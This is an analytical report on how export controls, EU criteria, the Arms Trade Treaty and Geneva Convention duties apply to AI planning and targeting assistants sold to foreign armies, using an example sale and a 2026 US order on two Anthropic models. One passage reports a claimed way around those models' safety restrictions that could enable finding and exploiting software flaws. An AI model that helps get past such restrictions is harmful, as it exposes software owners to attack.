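The main American rule, section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations, covers only the countries it names. In 2025 it applied to every item subject to the regulations when the customer was the Russian or Belarusian military. For China and a few other countries, it applied only to items on a separate list. Governments often amend these rules, so a supplier has to check the text in force on the day of the transfer.

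None of the three would normally affect a sale to a partner state that is under no embargo, whatever the tool does, because they depend mainly on the recipient. An unlisted tool that ranks targets for a friendly army may therefore need no licence, even though an assistant that fills in leave forms for an embargoed army may need one. Brockmann suggests extending the rules to other high-risk destinations and users, where a model might contribute to grave violations of human rights or IHL. That would suit decision-support tools better than the embargo test, but officials would face the diplomatically awkward task of judging how a friendly force behaves.

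### Models that anyone can download

Export controls generally do not apply to software that is in the public domain or on unrestricted retail sale, so a general-purpose model may be entirely exempt. If the supplier built the assistant on weights that anyone may download, the recipient could have obtained those weights itself.

But the exemption covers only the public part of the product. The supplier's own changes to the weights, its connections to the recipient's report database and its training course for analysts are not public. An assistant built on a freely available model can still need a licence because of what the supplier added.

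### The example sale, classified twice

The classification of the first delivery depends on how much the supplier adapted the assistant for military work, which the sale documents may not record. If the supplier installed its ordinary commercial product and the analysts wrote their own questions about courses of action, the munitions list probably does not cover the assistant. The assistant looks much more like software specially designed for command and intelligence if the supplier tuned the model on the recipient's doctrine and built in a template for courses of action.

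After the update, there is less doubt about whether the export needs a licence, because the supplier has added a function that has no civilian customer and has put it into the recipient's targeting work. The table assumes that the recipient is not under an embargo.

| Check | As first delivered | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| ML21, military software | Probably not covered if it is the standard commercial product; probably covered if the supplier adapted it for military planning | Probably covered |
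| ML22, military technology | Probably not | Possibly, if the new weights or training data are "required" for a listed item |
| Dual-use list | No entry for the model; check the encryption | The same |
| Catch-all rules | Do not normally apply | The same |
| Public-domain exemption | May free the underlying model, but not the supplier's additions | Does not free the ranking function |

The supplier should ask the licensing authority for a ruling before the first delivery and describe the planned uses in its request. If the request mentioned only "a text assistant for office use", the ruling would give the supplier little protection once the authority learned that the tool was for a military headquarters.

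The greater practical danger is that the supplier sends the update without anyone asking whether it needs a licence. Customs officers don't see it because it is sent as a download. Brockmann notes that authorities have to detect such transfers through specialised audits and digital forensics, and that some companies do not realise they are exporters. The supplier therefore needs a rule that its export staff must classify every new function before it goes to a foreign military.

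Clearer official guidance would help. Brockmann wants states to publish the end uses of AI that should trigger controls and to explain how they interpret "required" and "specially designed or modified". He also suggests new control-list entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so guidance from individual governments is likely to come sooner than a new entry on its common control list.

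### American controls on model weights

The State Department licenses most American military exports, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles dual-use items. BIS has tried to add models directly to the export control list, and the US position has changed repeatedly since the start of 2025.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also created a new entry, 4E091, for model weights. According to JD Supra, the entry imposed a worldwide licence requirement on closed-weight models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single arithmetical step, so the number measures how much computing was used to train the model.

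This kind of threshold is easier to apply than "specially designed", because a developer can count operations without judging anyone's purpose. But it is a poor guide to how a headquarters will use the model. A small model tuned to rank targets would have fallen below the threshold, even though a very large one would have needed a licence just to schedule fuel deliveries.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final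 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American dual-use controls no longer have a general entry for model weights. Between the announcement and the removal, the administration placed a far broader restriction on two particular models.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic about its new models Claude Fable 5, which was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system underlying it. The letter required a licence for any export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country, and for access by any foreign national, including people in the United States and Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day.

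The government was concerned about cyberattacks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safety restrictions. Without those restrictions, a user could use a model to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

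Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Commerce had sent such letters fairly often, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In this one, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Lutnick claimed two legal grounds.

One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. But the Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify what the models were necessary for, and that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at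 least 1996, when it had nothing to do with AI.

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the firm found no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

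The letter also treated remote access as an export. Anthropic's customers sent prompts over the internet and received replies, but did not receive the weights. Harvard Law Review published an essay on whether a provider has exported anything when a person abroad gets an answer from a model. BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. Companies had relied on its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website.

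American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, if this rule covers access to a model, an export can take place even when the model and the user are both in the country.

Critics objected to the procedure as well as the law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the letter was public, called the order's breadth unprecedented and complained that outsiders could not tell what threat it addressed. It was also unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, so some suspected that the government was targeting it. On 18 June, members of the House asked Commerce to name every authority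 it relied on and to explain its methods (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *letter to commerce department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government over the order. The company had built its product on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It told the federal court in Washington that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its complaint argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

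Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. In a second letter on 26 June, it exempted Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American and said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, and that Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place.

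On 30 June Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security problems, work on standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious use it found (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The objections to the legal grounds are strong, especially the conflict with BIS's own opinions, but they did not help any customer while the order was in force. A foreign headquarters that used either model over the internet would have lost access for more than two weeks, without warning and regardless of its contract. A headquarters with its own copy of the weights, like the recipient in the example sale, could have kept using the model, but the supplier would have needed a licence to send it an update.

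### Remote access since June

The withdrawal left open whether Commerce had the power to make the order. No ruling in Legion's case has been reported, and the court may now have nothing left to decide. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and there have been no reports since then that it has become law.

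The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips abroad if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule restricts some remote access by controlling the chips, so BIS does not have to call the remote use itself an export.

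The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn BIS's old position on remote access. The rule concerns rented computing power, so it does not settle how export rules treat a prompt to a finished model. A supplier that hosts the assistant on American servers and gives accounts to a partner state's analysts can still cite BIS's old opinions. After June, though, it would be unwise to promise the recipient that access will continue.

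Under the November rule, if a data centre starts serving the restricted companies after the chips have arrived, the party responsible then needs a licence, even if the original export was lawful. A similar rule would suit decision-support tools well. It could require a new licence when a recipient starts using a planning tool to rank targets, even if the supplier has delivered nothing new. It would be harder to enforce, because a foreign military headquarters is much less likely than a commercial data centre to report a change of use to another country's regulator.

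### Promotion by the same department

While BIS was restricting some exports, another part of the Commerce Department was helping companies export more. The American AI Exports Program, created under an executive order by President Trump, supports consortia that offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Applications to the programme closed on 30 June 2026, the day Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported that 78 had arrived.

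Commerce designated the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead the consortia, some leading several, and that they include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Salesforce leads another consortium. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the executive in charge of its bid also runs the company's government cloud business.

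A designated consortium still needs an export contract and any licence the export requires. American diplomats offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and the consortia get priority for federal financing referrals and licence processing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal, supplying only the layers it needs. If the supplier in the example sale were American, this route would suit it better than assembling a full package.

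Supporters of the American AI Exports Program see it as a way to keep American technology ahead of its rivals in foreign markets. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that it will approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway, and want the government to run it as economic statecraft. Their objection concerns public value more than military risk. The selection criteria include end use, which Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists with export control and cybersecurity under "national security posture". But a standing package has to suit many possible buyers, so Commerce cannot have examined how each of them would use it.

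The licensing officer who receives the assistant's targeting update should therefore give a designation little weight. Priority processing moves the application up the queue, but the officer still has to find out what the ranking function does and who will act on its output. The officer will find it harder to refuse a licence if ministers have already recommended the supplier to the recipient's government.

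## Judging the recipient and the exporting state's own legal duties

An officer who receives the application for the targeting update can already work out what the ranking function does. The officer must now judge the people who will use it and how likely the ranking is to help them break IHL. A wrong judgement endangers civilians and can put the exporting state in breach of its own obligations, some of which apply even when a sale needs no licence.

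### The recipient's record

EU officials assess applications against eight common criteria, which the member states adopted in 2008 and amended in April 2025. On Criterion Two, which deals with IHL, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) requires a member state to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the recipient might use the item "to commit or facilitate" serious violations. The 2008 version mentioned only use "in the commission of" violations. The addition of "facilitate" matters for decision-support tools because they don't carry out attacks but can lead to unlawful ones, for example by ranking a farm lorry as the top target. Britain's criteria have almost the same wording.

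The Council of the European Union's guide for licensing officers points out that a "clear risk" that the recipient "might" misuse an item takes less evidence to establish than a clear risk that it *will*. The officer therefore doesn't have to predict a particular unlawful attack. The guide recommends looking at the recipient's past and present conduct, its formal commitments, and its capacity to use the item lawfully and keep it from others.

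Suppose that, in the example sale, UN investigators have reported that the recipient's artillery hit three clinics in four years. The recipient investigated one of these strikes and punished nobody. According to the guide, isolated violations are not necessarily a reason to refuse, but a pattern of violations or a failure to punish them should cause serious concern. People could disagree about whether three strikes make a pattern. The failure to investigate two of them is easier to establish, and the officer can ask the recipient to explain it.

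The officer should also find out whether anything has changed since. A new government or an agreement to admit outside monitors would count in the recipient's favour. The guide's advice on internal repression warns that the passage of time alone is not a reliable sign of improvement. The same is surely true of unlawful attacks, since a force may have a clean recent record only because it has not been fighting.

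The middle column of the table summarises questions from the guide. These were written with arms in mind, so the last column adds questions that follow from how the ranking function works.

| Subject | What officers ask about any recipient | What to ask about the ranking function |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Must commanders prevent violations and act against those who commit them? | Who may reject a ranking, and would rejecting one harm that officer's career? |
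| Legal advisers | Do lawyers trained in IHL advise the forces? | Is a lawyer on duty in every shift, and does that lawyer see the original reports? |
| Training and doctrine | Do manuals, orders and exercises include IHL? | Do they cover targets that software has proposed? |
| Investigations | Does the state investigate violations, and can independent courts try them? | Could an investigator trace a strike back to the ranking behind it? |
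| Custody | Can the user store the item securely, and is theft or corruption a known problem? | Who can copy the model weights, and would anyone notice? |

A recipient can answer most of the middle column with documents. These show that the rules exist, but a force can employ lawyers and ignore their advice. The officer would learn more from one recent case in which a lawyer stopped an attack than from a copy of the manual.

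The answers about investigations probably deserve the most weight. A force that does not investigate civilian deaths may be hiding violations. It also cannot find out when its new software ranks the wrong targets, so the same error can continue for months.

The supplier might argue that a poor record is a reason to approve the sale, because better information would prevent mistakes. Whether this is right depends on why the artillery hit the clinics. If staff were working from old maps, a tool that checks each target against a current list of clinics could help. If commanders knew about the clinics and fired anyway, a ranking function would only give them more targets. The officer needs the investigation reports to tell these cases apart, but there are no reports for two of the three strikes.

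### The risk that the tool is passed on

Criterion Seven requires officials to consider whether the item might reach another user or serve another purpose. They must consider the recipient's technical ability to protect the item, its own export controls, and the risk of reverse engineering or "unintended technology transfer". Theft of the assistant's weights is harder to notice than theft of a crate of rifles, because someone can copy the weights and leave the original working on the server. The recipient may never find out.

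Diversion inside the recipient state is perhaps more likely than theft. An assistant that summarises patrol reports can summarise police reports about protesters just as well, and the interior ministry may need only a login to use it. Criterion Two also requires the exporting state to refuse a licence where there is a clear risk that the item might be used for internal repression. The user's guide suggests asking whether the exporting state would issue the licence if the end user were another branch of the security forces. If it would not, the officer needs good reasons to believe that the army will not share the assistant.

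Member states may grant a licence only if they have "reliable prior knowledge" of the end use. This knowledge usually comes from an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the item and for what. The 2025 amendment adds that member states may require the recipient to agree to verification. Inspectors cannot count copies of a file the way they count rifles in an armoury, and a certificate for "staff planning" would not reveal that analysts had begun to rank targets with the tool.

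The EU criteria also leave a gap. They apply to items on the military list, and to items on the dual-use list if the exporting state has serious grounds for believing that armed or security forces will use them. The first version of the assistant may be on neither list. The Council postponed deciding how to control technology that crosses borders as data, according to Baker McKenzie's *Council of the European Union publishes statement on EU export controls* (2025).

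### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires and covers

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, has more than 110 parties, including every EU state, Britain and China, but not the United States or Russia. Article 6(3) prohibits a state from authorising a transfer, whatever the benefit to security or trade, if it knows at the time that the items would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes specified in the article.

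Governments disagree about what counts as knowledge under Article 6. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024) records that some consider only actual knowledge sufficient, while others accept constructive knowledge, meaning what a state should have known. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with IHL, takes the second view. It argues that a state must refuse a transfer if information it holds, or could reasonably obtain, gives it substantial grounds to believe that the recipient would use the weapons for these crimes. On this view, an officer cannot avoid Article 6 by not reading the UN report on the clinics. The constructive standard seems better suited to the treaty's purpose, because requiring actual knowledge gives states a reason not to investigate.

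If Article 6 does not prohibit the export, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the recipient could use the items to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL or human rights law. The state must then consider measures to reduce the risk, such as a joint training programme. It must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

The treaty does not define that phrase. Some states told the working group that it means a clear or substantial risk, while others said it means that harm is more likely than not. Suppose the officer puts the chance that the ranking function will contribute to a serious violation at 30 percent. A state that requires harm to be more likely than not would approve the update, but one that refuses whenever there is a clear risk might well reject it.

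Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade and International Law* summarises a seminar of lawyers, researchers and campaigners in December 2025. Participants accused some governments, particularly Britain's, of defining "knowledge" and "overriding" more loosely now than when they negotiated the treaty. The seminar's organisers included a group that brings cases over arms exports, so the summary gives the critics' side more fully than the governments'. The group proposed that states formally declare that "overriding risk" means "clear risk".

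The treaty probably does not cover the assistant. Article 2 lists eight categories of conventional arms: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Article 3 adds ammunition. Article 4 adds parts and components, but only when the exporter sends them in a form that makes it possible to assemble the listed arms. The assistant is not needed to assemble or fire a howitzer.

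The case for treating software as a component is stronger when it is built into a weapon. Yet Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, considers it unresolved whether Article 4 covers AI software integral to an autonomous weapon, and warns that any interpretation must allow for peaceful uses of the same software. If the status of even that software is open to dispute, the case for including a separate program on a headquarters server is weak.

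This gap matters less where national law covers more than the treaty, which sets only a minimum. EU states apply Criterion Two to everything on their military list, including military software, so an EU officer would probably have to assess the targeting update for IHL risk even though the treaty does not require it. The gap matters more for the original assistant, and in states whose controls go no further than the treaty.

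### Duties that do not depend on a licence

In Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect for" the conventions in all circumstances. The article does not mention weapons or licences, so its wording does not exclude software.

The ICRC derives two duties from common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions. A state must not help others violate the conventions, so it must withhold weapons if facts or past patterns lead it to expect that the recipient would use them for violations. It must also do what it reasonably can to prevent violations when there is a foreseeable risk of them. This second duty applies at a much lower level of knowledge than Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires. Both duties cover every violation of the conventions, not only the gravest.

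The EU's user's guide largely agrees, and adds that arms exporters have particular influence because they can withhold the means of committing violations. The United States accepts that a state must ensure respect by its own forces, but rejects the broader reading that the article also obliges it to secure compliance by other states. Scholars disagree too, partly over what the drafters intended in 1949. The duty not to assist violations has wider support than the duty to prevent them, so an exporting state would be unwise to rely on the American position when it is supplying the tool itself.

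A separate rule makes a state responsible for helping another state break international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this rule in Article 16 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has accepted it as customary law. The assisting state is responsible only if it knows the circumstances of the unlawful act and the act would also be unlawful if the assisting state committed it. According to the Commission's commentary, it is enough that the help "contributed significantly" to the act, even if it was not essential.

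Lawyers disagree about the state of mind this requires. The commentary also indicates that the assisting state must intend to facilitate the unlawful act. On a strict reading, a government that sells a targeting tool for profit or to please an ally would almost never be responsible. Other lawyers think it is enough for the government to be practically certain that the unlawful act will happen, or to deliberately avoid finding out.

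In the example sale, three strikes on clinics before the export would probably not prove the exporting state's knowledge of a later unlawful attack. If a UN report after delivery showed that the assistant's rankings had led to two more such strikes, and the state then approved another update without asking for any change, it would find knowledge much harder to deny. The state could still dispute whether the ranking contributed significantly, because target staff, a validation board and a commander all came between the list and the strike.

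### The supplier's own due diligence

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies whether or not their government requires a licence. Under the principles, companies should identify how their business might harm people, prevent or reduce the harm, check whether their measures work and report on them. In armed conflict they should also respect international humanitarian law. The principles are not legally binding in themselves, but under them a company should investigate the risk before it sells rather than wait until it knows of a violation.

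Participants in the Geneva seminar said that arms companies check their own suppliers but resist checking what customers do with their products. They said the companies argue that a private firm should not investigate a sovereign state and that a government licence has already dealt with the risk.

The argument about sovereign customers has some force, because a government has embassies and intelligence services, while a software company may have only news reports and a sales team. But the supplier knows more than the government about the model, such as how often it invents a sighting or how its answers change with the wording of a question. Each therefore needs the other's information to assess the sale properly.

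The argument from licensing is weaker for software than for arms, since the first version of the assistant may need no licence. The supplier's knowledge also grows after delivery, because its engineers install updates, answer complaints and may see the recipient's data. The seminar's report describes AI targeting as a continuous service rather than the sale of an object, which complicates older ideas of supply. If an analyst asks the help desk why the assistant keeps ranking ambulances, the supplier learns something that no licensing officer knew. If it continues the service after that, it can no longer claim that it could not have known.

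Due diligence can also become a formality. Seminar participants warned that companies tend to examine legal and financial risks to themselves instead of risks to civilians, and that some now cite their due diligence as a defence against criminal charges. The officer should therefore ask to see what the supplier changed as a result of its review, because a review of the example sale that led to no change in the product, the contract or the choice of customer is weak evidence of care.

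### What the F-35 cases say about knowledge and discretion

Since 2023, claimants have asked several courts to stop military supplies to Israel because of its conduct in Gaza. Nicaragua sued Germany at the ICJ, arguing among other things that German arms exports breached the Genocide Convention and the Geneva Conventions. On 30 April 2024 the judges refused, by 15 votes to 1, to order emergency measures. They noted that the value of German licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. But they did not dismiss the case, and they reminded all states of their duty to avoid the risk that arms they supply will be used to violate the conventions. The reminder suggests that the judges took risk seriously as a legal standard, though they did not rule on how much risk or knowledge makes a state responsible.

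Dutch and British courts heard cases about exports of parts for the F-35 fighter aircraft, which Israel flies. In the Netherlands, a minister had granted a permanent export licence in 2016. After the war began in October 2023, the minister reviewed the licence and let the exports continue. Oxfam Novib and two other organisations went to court, and on 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the state to stop the exports. The court found a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft for serious violations of IHL in Gaza, according to Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025).

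The government appealed, and on 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court (2025) replaced the order with a narrower one. It held that a minister may review an existing licence when circumstances change but does not have to. A minister who does so must apply the criteria of the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU and stop the exports if there is a clear risk. The Supreme Court found that the minister had not applied that test, but that the Hague court should not have judged the risk itself, because judges must show great restraint on security and foreign policy. It gave the minister six weeks to decide again.

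PAX, one of the organisations that had sued, says in its statement *Crucial victory* that the government then kept the ban. Participants in the Geneva seminar pointed out, however, that the government had interpreted the 2024 order as covering only direct exports, so Dutch parts could still reach Israel through the shared F-35 stock, which is run from the United States.

The British government won its case even though it knew more about the risk of violations. On 2 September 2024 it suspended licences for items that Israel might use in Gaza, because the foreign secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with IHL and that there was a clear risk of serious violations. But it exempted parts for the shared F-35 stock. The defence secretary had advised that Britain could not withhold parts from Israel alone without disrupting the whole programme, and that this disruption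 would harm international security and American confidence in Britain and NATO.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. The High Court rejected the claim in June 2025, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November in *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State* (2025). Parliament had not made the treaties Al-Haq relied on part of British law, so the judges would not decide whether the exports breached them. Al-Haq also could not hold ministers to their own licensing criteria, because ministers had openly made the exemption outside those criteria. The High Court added that on a contested point of international law, judges should ask only whether the government's view was tenable.

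Neither British court decided whether the exports were lawful under IHL. *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, by GLAN, a campaign group critical of the ruling, calls this an accountability gap. The objection is fair, because nobody outside the government decided whether the exports complied with Britain's treaties. But judges are poorly placed to estimate how halting the supply of parts would affect NATO, and ministers answer to Parliament for that judgement.

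The two countries differed less over the facts than over domestic law. A Dutch decree binds ministers to the treaty and EU criteria when they decide on a licence, while British ministers could depart from their guidance. The outcome for the assistant could also depend on which country its supplier is in.

### What carries over to software

Both sets of cases began with a licensing decision. If the assistant needs no licence, there may be no such decision to challenge. Claimants would then have to rely on the broader duties that the British courts declined to interpret. This is another reason for a supplier or an official to make a written decision even when export law does not require one.

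The Dutch ruling also gives ministers a reason not to review licences, because the strict test applies only if they conduct a review. The Arms Trade Treaty has the same weakness, since it encourages but does not require states to reassess a licence when they learn something new. Treating each new function as a new export would help, because the officer would have to consider the recipient's latest conduct each time.

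Britain's argument for the exemption is much weaker for most software. Many countries draw F-35 parts from a common stock, and Britain said it could not exclude just one of them. The supplier of the assistant can normally withhold an update from one customer while sending it to others. An exporting state could make a similar argument about a system that allies share, such as NATO's Maven, but not about a separate copy for a single headquarters.

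An embargo on parts gradually grounds an aircraft, but if updates were suspended, the recipient could keep using the assistant because it holds the weights. The first approval therefore needs more care for software of this kind than for an aircraft part.

### What the recipient's public commitments are worth

The EU guide tells officers to examine a recipient's formal commitments, and a recipient of military AI may have several. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, with 159 votes in favour. It affirms that international law, including IHL, applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. A follow-up resolution a year later arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva for 2026. An officer can learn almost nothing about a particular recipient from its vote for either resolution. Most states voted for the first, whether their forces are careful or careless,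 and Yang notes that few states dispute that existing law applies.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, have produced more detailed but non-binding texts. Only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña endorsed the outcome, and the United States and China did not. Endorsement may therefore be slightly better evidence about a state than a UN vote is, but a state can decline to endorse for diplomatic reasons unrelated to how its headquarters works.

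The most useful text for the officer is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and nearly 60 states had endorsed by late 2024. It is not binding either, and no outside body checks compliance. But it covers decision-support tools as well as weapons, and its commitments are specific enough to check. Endorsing states agree to have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, to test systems for clearly defined uses, and to train staff to understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias. They also agree to build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

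Suppose the recipient in the example sale endorsed the declaration a year ago. The officer can ask for the name of the senior official responsible for the assistant, the training course for the 12 analysts on each shift, and the test results for the planning functions already in use. If the recipient has none of these, its endorsement should count for very little, and a state that never endorsed the declaration but can provide all three is a lower risk.

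The declaration does not address the concern about the clinics, so the officer could make the update conditional on the recipient investigating the two remaining strikes and sharing the findings. If the recipient agrees, the officer gets evidence of how its commanders and lawyers work, and may also learn whether better information would have prevented the strikes. If it refuses, the officer learns how it is likely to respond when a strike based on the assistant's ranking goes wrong.

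## Testing the model on the recipient's tasks

A disciplined force with good lawyers can still attack the wrong target if its software analyzes the evidence incorrectly. The officer therefore needs to know how well the assistant performs the recipient's tasks, as well as how the recipient behaves. The supplier should test the assistant on those tasks before the transfer, while the exporting state can still refuse permission.

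### Tests that already exist

AI companies publish many test results, but few of them help in deciding whether to export a model to a foreign military. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht, point out in *Testing the Limits* that the companies set most of their own safety standards. They add that the tests for deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military decision support or international law. Legislators have mostly followed the companies in prioritizing risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

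One supplier, Anthropic, has tested military skills directly. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports how well models find people from scattered clues. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse a set of simulated social-media posts that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. When it guessed where photographs were taken, its median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best human players on a similar task.

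These tests measure how much a malicious user could gain from a model, not how far a headquarters can rely on it. An error of 37 kilometres is impressive for a guess from a holiday photograph but too large to be useful in a target file. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests do not reproduce the task of determining a location on a battlefield in near-real time.

The US government is supposed to develop broader tests for its own forces. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, enacted in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models. The team is due by June 2026 and a department-wide framework of performance standards and testing procedures by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The framework will cover development and procurement (Congressional Research Service, 2026). AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model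 assessment and oversight")* says the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and the team closes by 2030. A separate section requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards that depend on risk, Lawfare reports.

The Pentagon may not have enough people for this testing. Government auditors found that its office for responsible AI had filled only three of 10 posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

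More rules may follow. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models faster. These measures all concern the Pentagon's own systems. An exporting state could borrow the Pentagon's methods once they exist, but an officer who has to decide on the assistant before then needs a test designed for this sale.

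### A test plan for the example sale

The plan below covers five properties of the assistant. The supplier and the officer should agree on the last column before testing starts, so that nobody can redefine an error after seeing the results.

| Property | Test | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Summarise the recipient's own past reports, where staff already know what happened | A claim that no report supports, or a missing fact that would have changed the plan |
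| Stability | Put the river question in 20 different wordings, five times each | A different recommendation from the same facts |
| Treatment of civilians | Rank lists that include farm lorries, ambulances and trucks beside a clinic | A protected person or object on the target list, or no warning about the clinic |
| Escalation | Draft plans for the same crisis with and without a deadline | Plans that leave out every less forceful option |
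| Missing or false data | Remove some reports and plant others that contradict the rest | A firm answer that does not mention the gap or the conflict |

If the recipient refuses to give secret reports to a foreign company, the recipient's staff can run the test on their own servers, using the supplier's procedure, with an observer from the exporting state. Testing on public documents in English would be easier, but it would not show whether the model can interpret the recipient's language, abbreviations and village names.

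### Missing and contradictory reports

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on bad data. They turned real conflicts since 1945 into 136 anonymous scenarios and asked nine models to plan for them. They then removed or falsified some of the information and scored the plans again, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best. It scored 0.84 with full information, 0.82 with 20 percent of the sentences removed, 0.74 with 40 percent removed and 0.52 with 60 percent removed. Contradictions lowered its score more than missing sentences did, to 0.48 when 40 percent of the data conflicted with other reports.

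The models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. When facts about terrain and civilians were missing, they often compared troop numbers instead. When two reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. In the river case, the assistant might predict a crossing because the division is large, even without a recent report of bridging equipment. An analyst who read only the summary would not know that the main evidence was missing.

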